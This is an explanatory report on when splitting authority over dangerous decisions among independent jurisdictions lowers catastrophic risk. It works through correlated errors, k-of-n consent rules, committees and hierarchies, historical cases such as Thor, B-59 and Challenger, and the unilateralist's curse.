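# When does dividing decision authority among independent jurisdictions reduce catastrophic risk?

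## What does it mean to divide authority over a dangerous decision?

Dividing decision authority means giving several bodies, instead of one, a say over an act that could do great harm. Constitutions do this by requiring two chambers and a president to agree on a law, and treaties do it among states. Engineers do something similar when they fit an aircraft with more engines than it needs to stay in the air. Each arrangement is meant to keep one body's mistake, or one engine's failure, from causing a disaster on its own.

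The simplest argument for dividing authority is arithmetic. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if n authorities all make a mistake, that each does so with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then pⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, two authorities reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 and three reduce it to 1 in a million, even though no authority has become better at its job. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, makes the same calculation for engineered components. If a component has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, two such components have a 0.00000001 chance of both failing, a ten-thousandfold improvement that nobody had to demonstrate in a laboratory. Downer adds that critics of such calculations object to the multiplication, and rarely to the spare component, because the multiplication assumes that every authority must err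 and that the errors are unconnected.

### Jurisdictions and their errors

A jurisdiction here is any actor with its own authority over a decision or a domain, such as a state, an agency, a firm or an AI system. An office that approves whatever the minister has signed isn't a second jurisdiction, because it has no authority of its own.

A jurisdiction can make two kinds of error. It commits a wrong act when it does or approves something harmful that it should have refused, such as licensing a medicine that injures people. It commits a wrong refusal when it fails to do or approve something needed, such as licensing a medicine that would save lives. *Redundancy* (Bednar, 2012), a chapter on how federations hold together, describes the same two errors in a federation's safeguards, which can punish too often or not often enough. Either error can be catastrophic, for example if a laboratory releases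 a dangerous pathogen or a government declines to order a necessary evacuation.

The two errors also trade off against each other. A body that refuses everything never commits a wrong act, but it isn't safe, because it also fails to act when it should. So a claim that an arrangement "reduces risk" is incomplete unless it specifies which error the arrangement reduces and how it affects the other.

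### Joint consent, unilateral power and separate domains

Under joint consent, an act goes ahead only if several jurisdictions approve it. Some safe-deposit boxes, for example, open only with both the customer's key and the bank's. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution authorising the use of force. If approval by any k of n jurisdictions is enough, the arrangement is called a k-of-n rule, and unanimity is n-of-n.

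Under unilateral power, any one jurisdiction can take an action that affects everyone. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, for example, and each could start a nuclear war without the consent of the other eight. This is a 1-of-n rule in the notation of the previous paragraph, at the opposite end of the scale from unanimity.

With separate domains, each jurisdiction decides only for its own part of the whole. For example, each household on a street decides whether to fit smoke alarms, and each country licenses the nuclear reactors on its own soil. The domains are separate only to the extent that the damage stays where the decision was made. Fire can spread through a terrace of joined houses, and fallout can drift across borders. To the extent that damage spreads, the neighbours are subject to the unilateral power of whoever made the decision, even if the domains are separate on the map or in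 law.

How authority is divided determines which errors must coincide to cause harm. The same five authorities, with unchanged staff and error rates, can be very safe under one arrangement and dangerous under another.

| Arrangement | A harmful act goes ahead if | A needed act fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Joint consent, unanimity | all n commit a wrong act | one commits a wrong refusal |
| Joint consent, k-of-n | at least k commit a wrong act | at least n − k + 1 commit a wrong refusal |
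| Unilateral power | one commits a wrong act | all n commit a wrong refusal |
| Separate domains | one errs, for its own part; all must err for the whole | one errs, for its own part; all must err for the whole |

The first and third rows show opposite patterns, both familiar to engineers. Jonathan Bendor, a political scientist who wrote on redundancy in government, used car brakes to illustrate the favourable one, in a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes. If either of two independent circuits can stop the car and each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. With a third circuit, all three fail one time in a thousand. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on American military procurement, describes the unfavourable pattern in a production process with a hundred steps, each 99% reliable, all of which must work. The whole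 process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

Under a unanimity rule, any one authority can stop a harmful proposal, but a needed proposal goes ahead only if every authority approves it. The next section covers how large this gain and loss are under particular rules. The report then turns to the unilateralist's curse, the problem with letting any one authority act alone.

### Independence and correlation

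Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent, as with rolls of two fair dice. Each die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six. There are 36 equally likely pairs of faces, and one is a double six, so its probability is 1/36, which is 1/6 times 1/6. Multiplying works here because knowing that the first die landed on six doesn't change the second die's 1/6 chance of doing the same.

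The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B *given that A has happened*. If A and B are independent, A does not change the probability of B, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Jurisdictions are independent in this sense when an error by one does not change the probability of an error by another.

If the two dice are perfectly correlated, glued together so that they always show the same face, each still lands on six 1/6 of the time, and someone watching only one would notice nothing odd. But the chance of a double six rises from 1/36 to 1/6, so the second die adds no protection. Correlation can also be negative. The top and bottom faces of a single die each show a six 1/6 of the time, but never together.

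Most real cases lie between full independence and perfect correlation, and outcomes can be correlated even when neither influences the other. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. You draw a coin without knowing which it is and toss it twice. Each toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, so if the tosses were independent, the chance of two heads would be 25%. It is actually 41%, the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. The tosses are correlated because they share the same unknown coin, and for anyone who knows which coin it is, they are independent. This is called conditional independence, which means independence once some shared circumstance is held fixed. For authorities judging a proposal, that circumstance might be how hard the case is.

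A single number, the correlation coefficient ρ, measures how far two such events depart from independence. It is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always occur together. For two authorities that each err with probability p,

probability that both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

When p is 10%, the joint risk is 1% if the errors are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. A seemingly weak correlation of 0.2 gives a joint risk of 2.8%, nearly three times the independent figure. The proportional increase is larger when errors are rarer. When p is 1%, the same correlation multiplies the joint risk by about 21.

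With three or more authorities, every pair can be independent even though the group is not, a problem the mathematics site MathPages works through. Suppose two fair coins determine whether three committees err. The first errs when coin one lands heads, the second when coin two lands heads, and the third when the two coins match. Each committee errs half the time, and any two err together a quarter of the time, as independence requires. But whenever the first two err, both coins show heads, so the third errs too. All three therefore err together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth given by pⁿ, and an auditor who compared the committees only in pairs would not detect the dependence.

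### Separate organisations, separate errors

Separate bodies do not necessarily make independent errors. Bodies are separate when they have different staff, governing laws and budgets, which anyone can check against an organisation chart. Their errors are independent only if an error by one makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Evidence of that has to come from a record of how the bodies erred on the same cases, or from an argument about what causes their errors.

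Organisational separation does not guarantee independent errors, and it is not always needed for them. Two clerks in one office who each type up the same column of figures will mostly slip in different places, so their errors may be close to independent even though they share a manager. But two agencies in different capitals may both approve a disastrous plan because both relied on the same false report. That report is a shared cause of failure, like the volcanic ash that stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 in 1982, an incident Downer recounts.

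An engineering paper, *Redundancy Killers* (1998), sorts pairs of failures into three kinds, which also apply to authorities. The two failures may be unrelated, one may cause the other (as when an agency approves a proposal because another agency already has), or something outside may cause both. Multiplying the individual probabilities gives the probability of both failures only when they are unrelated. Organisational separation helps where it blocks one of the other two routes. For example, an agency that controls its own budget is harder to pressure. Separation is therefore a reason to expect some independence, but it is a poor substitute for checking whether the failures are independent.

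### Madison and Landau

The idea of protection through division is much older than the mathematics. In February 1788 a New York newspaper printed *The Federalist 51*, an essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both later claimed it, and the internal evidence favours Madison. *The Federalist 51* argued that the people would first divide power between the state and federal governments, then divide each government's share among separate departments, so that "a double security arises to the rights of the people."

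Much of the essay is about what we would now call independence. Each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for pay. Applied strictly, the principle would require the people to choose the executive, legislature and judges through channels with no communication between them. Madison allowed exceptions, above all for judges, who need special qualifications and whose permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them. He wanted the legislature, as the strongest branch, to be split into chambers elected in different ways and as little connected as their common functions and their "common dependence on the society" would permit. With that last phrase he concedes a limit, since two chambers that answer to the same public can be carried away by the same enthusiasm.

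The executive's veto is a form of joint consent, and the essay describes how it can lead to both errors. A president with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions, letting a bad law through, and might abuse it on extraordinary ones, blocking a good law.

Still, Madison's argument differs slightly from the argument from pⁿ, which requires errors to be statistically independent. Madison feared ambition more than honest error, and his remedy was to set one office-holder's ambition against another's. His departments are separate in their appointments and pay, but their conduct isn't statistically independent, because each watches the others and resists them. The protection comes from this rivalry, which requires each department to know what the others are doing.

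Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, moved the argument from rivalry to reliability. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. Something was wrong with the rudder, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system" and that this redundancy makes it reliable.

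Landau challenged the doctrine that good administration means no duplication or overlap between offices. He drew on a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a dependable computer out of thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. As Downer explains it, von Neumann proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. The whole could then be more reliable than any of its parts. In the passage that Acquisition Talk reproduces, Landau stressed that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". In Bendor's brake example, each added circuit costs about as much as the last one and divides the risk by ten.

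Landau made this argument for decades. In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) argue that the pursuit of efficiency strips an organisation of the spares that protect it, until the failure of one part can endanger the whole. One of their cases is Chrysler, which had adopted an assembly line that kept no stock of parts. Soon afterwards, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike.

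Doran reports in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) that some legal scholars later defended overlapping programmes on the engineers' grounds, though the dominant academic view still treated such overlap as waste. On this defence, food stamps and the earned income tax credit (a wage subsidy paid through the tax system) both relieve poverty, and the success of one "should be independent" of the success of the other. This assumes an independence that the programmes may not have, because both get their money and their rules from the same Congress, and one budget vote could damage both.

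Landau's analogy between agencies and engines already had this weakness. Engines do not change their behavior in response to one another, but an agency may slacken because it counts on a second agency, or may compete with it. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticizes the earlier literature for taking the agencies' conduct as given. Landau gives strong reasons to reject the belief that overlap is always waste, but much weaker reasons to trust any particular estimate of how much safety it adds.

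### Five jurisdictions at ten per cent

The calculations that follow use an example in which five jurisdictions consider proposals, some harmful and some needed. Each jurisdiction has a 10% chance of approving a harmful proposal and a 10% chance of rejecting a needed one.

The error rates don't describe any real authority. Both are set at ten per cent to keep the arithmetic simple, but a cautious regulator would have fewer wrong acts and more wrong refusals. The example also doesn't specify what share of proposals are harmful. That share matters a good deal when choosing between rules, because a rule that blocks nearly everything looks much better when most proposals are harmful.

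Each jurisdiction's error rate also doesn't determine how the errors are related. Suppose each of five jurisdictions errs whenever a ten-sided die shows a one. If they roll separate dice, their errors are independent and the probabilities can be multiplied. If they all read the same die, each still errs 10% of the time, but they all err together, so requiring all five to consent is no safer than asking one.

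## How much safer is a decision that needs several consents?

If the five jurisdictions err independently, a unanimity rule lets through only one in 100,000 harmful proposals. It also blocks 41% of needed proposals, since a single mistaken refusal is enough. Requiring only four or three approvals blocks fewer needed proposals but lets more harmful ones through. Every figure below assumes independence, and correlated errors would make the smallest figures much larger.

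### Counting the approvals

Under a four-of-five rule, a harmful proposal passes if at least four jurisdictions approve it. The chance that the first four approve and the fifth refuses is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009%. Any of the five could be the lone refuser, so the chance of exactly four approvals is five times that, or 0.045%. Adding the 0.001% chance that all five approve gives a 0.046% chance that the proposal passes.

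The same reasoning works for any k-of-n rule. Write p for the chance that one jurisdiction approves, and C(n, j) for the number of ways to pick j approvers out of n. The proposal passes if k or more approve, so

probability of approval = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) uses this formula twice, with a higher value of p for good projects than for bad ones. In the running example, p is 90% for needed proposals and 10% for harmful ones.

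| Rule | Wrong act (share of harmful proposals approved) | Wrong refusal (share of needed proposals blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| One jurisdiction alone | 10% | 10% |
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five jurisdictions makes wrong acts and wrong refusals each nearly twelve times less likely than leaving the decision to a single jurisdiction. This requires four more reviewers but no trade-off between the two errors. Raising the threshold further reduces wrong acts but increases wrong refusals. Moving from three approvals to four cuts wrong acts by a factor of about 19 and multiplies wrong refusals by 9.5. Moving from four to five cuts wrong acts by a factor of 46 and multiplies wrong refusals by five.

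### Choosing the rule from the losses

Those factors misleadingly make the last step in the table, from four of five consents to unanimity, look like the best one. It is a large proportional cut in a risk that is already tiny. Unanimity prevents 45 more wrong acts per 100,000 harmful proposals than a four-of-five rule does, but it adds 32,805 wrong refusals per 100,000 needed proposals.

If harmful and needed proposals are equally common, unanimity is therefore better than four of five only if a wrong act does more than 32,805 ÷ 45 = 729 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Requiring four approvals instead of three prevents 810 wrong acts and adds 7,290 wrong refusals, so it is worthwhile if a wrong act does more than 9 times as much harm. If a wrong act does 100 times as much harm, four of five is the best rule. If a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per proposal is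 0.43 under three of five, 0.064 under four of five and 0.21 under unanimity.

If a wrong approval does more than 59,049 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, banning the whole class of proposals is better than letting five jurisdictions judge them, even if approval must be unanimous. An act that might kill a million people passes this threshold if each wrong refusal leads to ten deaths, because the ratio is then 100,000.

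The best rule depends on the mix of proposals as much as on the losses. Sah and Stiglitz combine the two in one number, β, which is the loss ratio multiplied by the number of harmful proposals for each needed one. Suppose a wrong act still causes 100 times the loss of a wrong refusal. If only one proposal in a hundred is harmful, β is about 1 and the best rule is three consents out of five. If nine in ten are harmful, β is 900 and the best rule is unanimity. Nobody will know β precisely for a catastrophic risk, but a rough estimate is often enough to choose the rule, because above 1 the best rule changes only at 9, 729 and 59,049.

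*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) helps explain why the thresholds fall where they do by treating votes as evidence. In the running example, an approval is nine times as likely if the proposal is needed than if it is harmful, and a refusal is nine times as likely if it is harmful, so one refusal cancels one approval. A vote of three to two leaves one net approval, which favours the proposal by 9 to 1. A vote of four to one leaves three, which favours it by 9³, or 729, to 1. The best threshold is the smallest number of approvals at which the expected gain from going ahead is positive.

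It follows that the margin matters, and the percentage doesn't. At a β of 100, an odd-sized group with these error rates needs three more approvals than refusals, whatever its size. That means four of five, but only 52 of 101. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same result for members whose two error rates are equal, finding that the best rule approaches a simple majority as the committee grows. A treaty that fixes the threshold at three quarters is, on this arithmetic, getting stricter with every new member. (Though 101 independent judgments would be a remarkable thing to find.)

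If β is above 1, more accurate judges justify a laxer rule. If each jurisdiction's two error rates fell from 10% to 5%, the threshold for unanimity would rise from 729 to 6,859. Cautious judges also justify a laxer rule. Sah finds that when members are more likely to block a good project than to pass a bad one, the best rule for an average mix of projects requires less than a majority.

### When the danger lies in refusing

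The same arithmetic applies when refusal is more dangerous than approval. If a river threatens to flood a town, wrongly refusing to order an evacuation may do a hundred times as much harm as ordering a needless one. For an equal mix, β is then 1/100, and the best rule is to require two consents out of five. If β is below 1/729, any one jurisdiction should be able to give the order.

Delay has the same effect as refusal when time is short. Suppose each of the five answers within the hour nine times in ten, independently of how it judges the case. Each then gives a timely and correct yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. All five do so only 35% of the time, so under unanimity the town gets its order in time in about one flood in three, even though each jurisdiction is 90% reliable in both timing and judgment. At least four give a timely and correct yes 76% of the time. Sah notes more generally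 that spending longer on a decision may make it less fallible but also less valuable, and that coordination delays probably do more harm the faster conditions change.

The value of requiring several consents therefore depends largely on which act needs them. Unanimity works well for launching a rocket, because any one person can stop the launch and stopping on the pad is safe. It works much less well for approving a vaccine during an epidemic, where refusing is also dangerous and the choice of k has to depend on the losses from wrongly approving and wrongly refusing.

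### Small risks over many decisions

A 0.001% risk per harmful proposal adds up when a body decides often. Over 1,000 harmful proposals, the chance that a unanimity rule lets at least one through is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. Under a four-of-five rule, which looked nearly as safe, the chance is 37%, and a three-of-five rule almost certainly lets at least one through. If a single wrong act could not be undone, the risk should be calculated over all the harmful proposals expected during the life of the arrangement.

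The same unanimity rule would also wrongly block about 410 of 1,000 needed proposals. But a refusal, unlike a catastrophe, can often be reversed, because the proposer can try again. If the five jurisdictions judge afresh each time, a needed proposal wins unanimous consent within three attempts 93% of the time, and a harmful one 0.003% of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single vote that requires four of five consents. However, a body that reads the same file again will mostly repeat its mistake, and the proposer of a harmful scheme can also keep trying beyond three attempts.

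### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1984 working paper by Sah and Stiglitz that became a journal article in 1986, examines how an organisation's structure changes the errors it makes, even if the people in it stay the same. It compares two organisations with two reviewers each. In a hierarchy, a project needs both reviewers' approval, and it reaches the senior reviewer only if the junior one approves it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project alone, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. These two arrangements are joint consent and unilateral power, respectively.

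At the running example's error rates, the hierarchy accepts 1% of harmful proposals and rejects 19% of needed ones, while the polyarchy accepts 19% of harmful proposals and rejects 1% of needed ones. Whenever reviewers are neither perfect nor always wrong, a polyarchy accepts more harmful proposals than a hierarchy and rejects fewer needed ones.

Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, reduce the choice between a polyarchy and a hierarchy to a question about split votes. The two organisations act differently only when one reviewer approves a proposal and the other refuses it. The polyarchy then goes ahead, while the hierarchy stops. A second consent is therefore worth having exactly when a proposal with a split vote would do more harm than good on average. In the running example, a needed proposal and a harmful one each have an 18% chance of splitting the reviewers,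 so the second consent is worth having whenever β is above 1.

In the 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchy to be the more plausible ones. They were thinking of business projects, where a mistake typically loses the money invested. If a mistake could instead kill thousands of people, the same formula usually favours hierarchy. Their argument for polyarchy still holds for ideas whose failure does little harm. Sah's examples are the photocopier, for which almost every major office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market, and the Black–Scholes paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two economics journals rejected before one of them changed its mind. He adds that inventors stop producing unfamiliar ideas for a system that nearly always rejects them, and the ideas lost this way won't appear in any record of decisions.

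The 1988 paper adds committees, in which all n members review each project simultaneously, and includes the cost of reviewing. A committee of five carries out five reviews per proposal. A five-level hierarchy makes the same errors as a unanimous committee of five but stops at the first refusal, so it averages 1.1 reviews for a harmful proposal and 4.1 for a needed one, or 2.6 for an equal mix. The hierarchy takes longer because its reviews happen one after another, and Sah and Stiglitz rank hierarchies as the slowest of the three forms and committees as the fastest. They also find that when members become more expensive, the best committee has fewer members and needs fewer approvals, but the number of members falls by more.

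Requiring another consent can increase expected loss even when review is free. In a group that must be unanimous, a second consent reduces expected loss if β exceeds 1, a third if it exceeds 9, a fourth if it exceeds 81, and a fifth if it exceeds 729. If β is 100, requiring a fifth consent therefore makes the group worse. Adding a fifth jurisdiction is very useful if the rule stays at four approvals, because it can then make up for another jurisdiction's wrong refusal. Four of five has about a third of the expected loss of four of four. Landau's case for redundancy was about spares of this kind, so it doesn't support adding a fifth veto.

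### Reliable circuits from unreliable relays

In principle, enough reviewers can make both errors as rare as desired. The best-known proof concerns relays, or electrically operated switches. A relay can stay open when it should close or close when it should stay open, which makes it a fair model of a jurisdiction. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays, properly connected, can form a circuit of any desired reliability, however unreliable each relay is. Sah points out that the relays do need some capacity to perform. Their failures must also be independent, and *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) describes the relays in the model as independent, identically distributed random variables.

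Drăgoi and Beiu (2019) explain the method in *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks*. It replaces every device in a small network with a copy of the whole network, then repeats the process. If each device is closed independently with probability p, two in series conduct with probability p², because both must be closed, and two in parallel conduct with probability 1 − (1 − p)², because either is enough. With more repetitions, the circuit's behaviour approaches a step function, so it almost never conducts when p is below some threshold and almost always does when p is above it.

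A small network of reviewers could consist of two pairs, where both members of a pair must agree and either pair can approve. These four people accept 2.0% of harmful proposals and block 3.6% of needed ones, compared with 10% each for a single reviewer. Replacing each person with another such group of four brings the total to sixteen people and reduces the errors to 0.08% and 0.5%. With sixty-four people, the errors fall to about 0.0001% and 0.01%. Each added layer raises approval rates that are above a threshold of 62% and lowers those below it. The reviewers in the running example approve 10% of harmful proposals and 90% of needed ones, so adding layers reduces both errors. If they approved only 60% of needed proposals, each added layer would block more of them.

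In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz argue that the layered arrangement approaches perfection because it can use an unlimited number of components, not because of its clever layout. An ordinary committee also approaches perfection as it grows, provided that the required share of approvals lies between each member's chance of approving a bad project and their chance of approving a good one. In the running example, fifteen jurisdictions voting by simple majority make each error 0.0034% of the time, less often than the sixteen people arranged in layers.

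Sah later called the theorem "not of much organizational use". His first reason is that an infinite number of components has an infinite cost. That is true, but real organisations don't need perfection, and fifteen components have a finite cost. His second, stronger reason is that people garble what they tell each other and contaminate each other's judgment, so adding more of them need not bring perfect decisions even if they cost nothing. Suppose the office that counts the approvals records one in a thousand refused proposals as approved. The chance of a wrong act then can't fall much below 0.1%, a hundred times the figure for unanimity, however many jurisdictions vote.

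Von Neumann met the same difficulty with unreliable computers. Shannon (1958) explains in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote isn't enough, because the parts that take the vote are unreliable too. Von Neumann got round this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines. Starting from a part that errs once in 200 times, his scheme reaches an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but it needs 60,000 parts for every original one. That may be feasible with brain cells, but an organisation has reason to spend money on the counting office before recruiting a sixth approver.

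### Thor, B-59 and Challenger

Real cases of joint consent over catastrophic acts are rare, and they say less about the size of the benefit than their fame suggests.

Between 1958 and 1963 Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles with nuclear warheads. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles and the United States kept custody of the warheads. A launch needed two keys, one held by a British officer and one by an American officer, and each officer answered to his own government. This two-of-two rule gave each government a veto, but it also meant Britain couldn't count on the missiles in a war that the United States wanted to stay out of.

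No one launched a Thor in anger or by mistake. But sixty missiles over five years make at most 300 missile-years, and having no unauthorised launches in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 1% per missile per year. There are no recorded unauthorised launches of nuclear missiles under one country's control either. We therefore can't tell from the Thor record how much safer the second key made the missiles, and nobody knows of an occasion when one officer wanted to turn his key and the other refused.

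The Soviet submarine B-59 may have come closer to such an occasion. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American crews were dropping small signalling charges to force it to the surface, apparently unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In the popular version, three officers had to consent to firing it, and only Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, refused.

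Much of this account is disputed. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and accounts differ on whether Arkhipov had a formal veto or only the standing to calm the captain. If the popular version is right, a third consent was needed only because Arkhipov happened to be travelling on that boat, and the others needed only two. Orlov also described the officers conferring, which is different from casting three independent votes. The episode makes it plausible that giving one more person a say can prevent a disaster, but we can't estimate how likely that is from a single disputed event.

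A chain of reviewers failed to stop the unsafe launch of the space shuttle Challenger. C. F. Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extended Landau's theory of redundancy to cover both kinds of error. Reviews in series guard against launching an unsafe shuttle, and reviews in parallel guard against grounding a safe one. Heimann argued that NASA, under budget and schedule pressure, had increasingly focused on avoiding needless delays and had weakened its protection against unsafe launches.

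Formally, the shuttle still had to pass several levels of review. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The officials at the top of the launch chain never heard about the objection, so their consent added very little safety. This is an example of Sah's garbled communication within a hierarchy.

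It is harder to say how much the structure was to blame. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, and one loss in 25 is compatible with a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 20% per flight, so we can't tell from the accident rate whether Heimann's explanation is right or the cause was a faulty booster joint and bad luck. The record of who knew about the engineers' objection that night, and how far up the chain it went, is better evidence for his view.

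## What happens when each jurisdiction can act alone?

Dividing authority increases the risk if any one of the five jurisdictions can carry out a proposal by itself. A harmful proposal then goes ahead 41% of the time, four times as often as if one jurisdiction had sole charge. Division can make total ruin very unlikely if each jurisdiction decides only for its own territory and the damage stays inside the territory where it began.

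The 41% comes from working out the chance that nobody acts. Each jurisdiction refuses a harmful proposal 90% of the time, so all five refuse with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and in the other 41% of cases at least one goes ahead. In general,

probability that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of n independent jurisdictions has a small probability p of wrongly approving a harmful proposal, the chance that at least one carries it out is roughly n times p. With a 10% error rate, at least one of twenty jurisdictions would carry out a harmful proposal 88% of the time, and with a 1% error rate, 18% of the time. For five jurisdictions to pose the same 10% risk as a single one, each would have to err only 2.1% of the time. Repeating the decision has the same effect as adding jurisdictions, because a jurisdiction that judges the question afresh every year could err each time.

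In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits into Australia, but virtually nobody had. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, which everyone else's restraint had done nothing to prevent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their hypothetical cases, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so it sprays the particles and cools the planet.

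Their model gives an initiative a true value V, which is negative if the initiative does more harm than good. Each agent estimates V with an independent error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If V is −1, an agent goes wrong only when its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. With four such agents the chance that at least one acts is 49.9%, and with five it is 58%. With ten it is 82%. (Bostrom and colleagues describe the risk as passing 50% at four agents, which is a hair too high.)

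Each agent in this model wants the common good, and its errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. But the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. When V is −1, the average of five estimates is usually close to −1, but the highest of the five is +0.16 on average. Real actors may also go ahead because they are racing one another, which a later section discusses.

The curse is weaker for initiatives that are plainly terrible. If V is −2, at least one of five agents goes ahead 11% of the time, and if V is −3, only 0.7%. These probabilities depend on the size of the harm relative to the size of the agents' errors. The errors may also be very large for an act that nobody has tried before, so the chance of a catastrophic act going ahead may not be this low.

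### Raising the bar

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. They ask what the item would be worth if theirs were the highest bid, because they pay only if they win.

An agent who can act alone should reason in the same way. Its choice matters only if no one else acts, so it should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that every other agent has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this should make the agent. In their example, V follows a bell curve centred on zero, so initiatives are as likely to be good as bad. An agent on its own should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above about 1.

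The same formula gives a bar of about 1.13 for five agents. If all five use this bar, the chance that they carry out an initiative worth −1 falls from 58% to 8%, but the chance that they fail to carry out an initiative worth +1 rises from 0.01% to about 5%.

Sah had described this correction in 1991 for reviewers in a polyarchy, who can each accept a project alone. Each should set a higher bar than a reviewer in a hierarchy, because no later reviewer will catch a bad project it accepts, and because the other reviewer has already rejected some of the projects it sees.

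To make the correction, each agent has to know roughly how many others could act, how large everyone's errors are, and that the others are using the same bar. A laboratory that wrongly believes it alone has made a discovery will set its bar at zero. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

### Rational agents who can't talk

Some people have objected that the curse is a problem only for irrational agents, since rational ones would correct for it. The running example, where each jurisdiction only reaches a yes or a no, shows to what extent this is true. Suppose that harmful and needed proposals are equally common, and that approving a harmful one is as bad as rejecting a needed one.

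A jurisdiction that favours the proposal supposes that no other does. The other four must then have judged it harmful. One favourable judgment against four unfavourable ones makes the odds 729 to 1 that the proposal is harmful, so the jurisdiction should refuse. But if all five reason like this, nobody acts, whatever they think of the proposal. The inaction of the other four then carries no information, so the jurisdiction's own favourable judgment is again a good reason to act, and the argument is circular.

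The solution is for each jurisdiction to act on a favourable judgment only some of the time. If all jurisdictions use the same probability of acting, the best value here is almost exactly one half. Harmful proposals then go ahead 23% of the time, and needed ones fail 5% of the time.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that a rule of this kind is stable. He assumed that the agents want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate. If they have found the best rule that they could all follow, no single agent can improve the outcome by departing from it, which makes the rule a Nash equilibrium. This is because a change by one agent has the same effect as all n agents each making a change 1/n the size, and no shared change can improve on the best shared rule.

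The equilibrium is weak when it involves chance. In the running example, any one jurisdiction could start acting on every favourable judgment without changing the expected loss, so the first to break the rule neither gains nor loses. If two jurisdictions did this, the expected loss would rise.

Armstrong also points out that agents with different roles might do better than agents who all follow one rule, and in this example they do. If four jurisdictions stand aside and let the fifth decide, each type of error happens 10% of the time. The average error rate is then 10%, compared with 14% under the best shared rule and just over 20% if each jurisdiction acts on its own judgment.

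If a wrong act does more than nine times the harm of a wrong refusal, the best shared rule for jurisdictions that can't communicate is never to act, because a single approval favours a proposal by only 9 to 1. This rule prevents wrong acts, but it also blocks every needed proposal. If a wrong act does 100 times the harm of a wrong refusal, the average loss under the rule is nearly eight times the loss under a four-of-five vote. Rational jurisdictions can therefore avoid the worst of the curse on their own, but for the most dangerous acts their restraint is a poor replacement for a vote.

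### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning agents follow a principle of conformity. An agent who could act or block something alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. Agents can do this by sharing their evidence, raising their thresholds for acting or blocking, or deferring to a group procedure even if they still privately disagree. The options compare as follows for five agents in the 2016 model.

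| How five agents decide | An initiative worth −1 goes ahead | An initiative worth +1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
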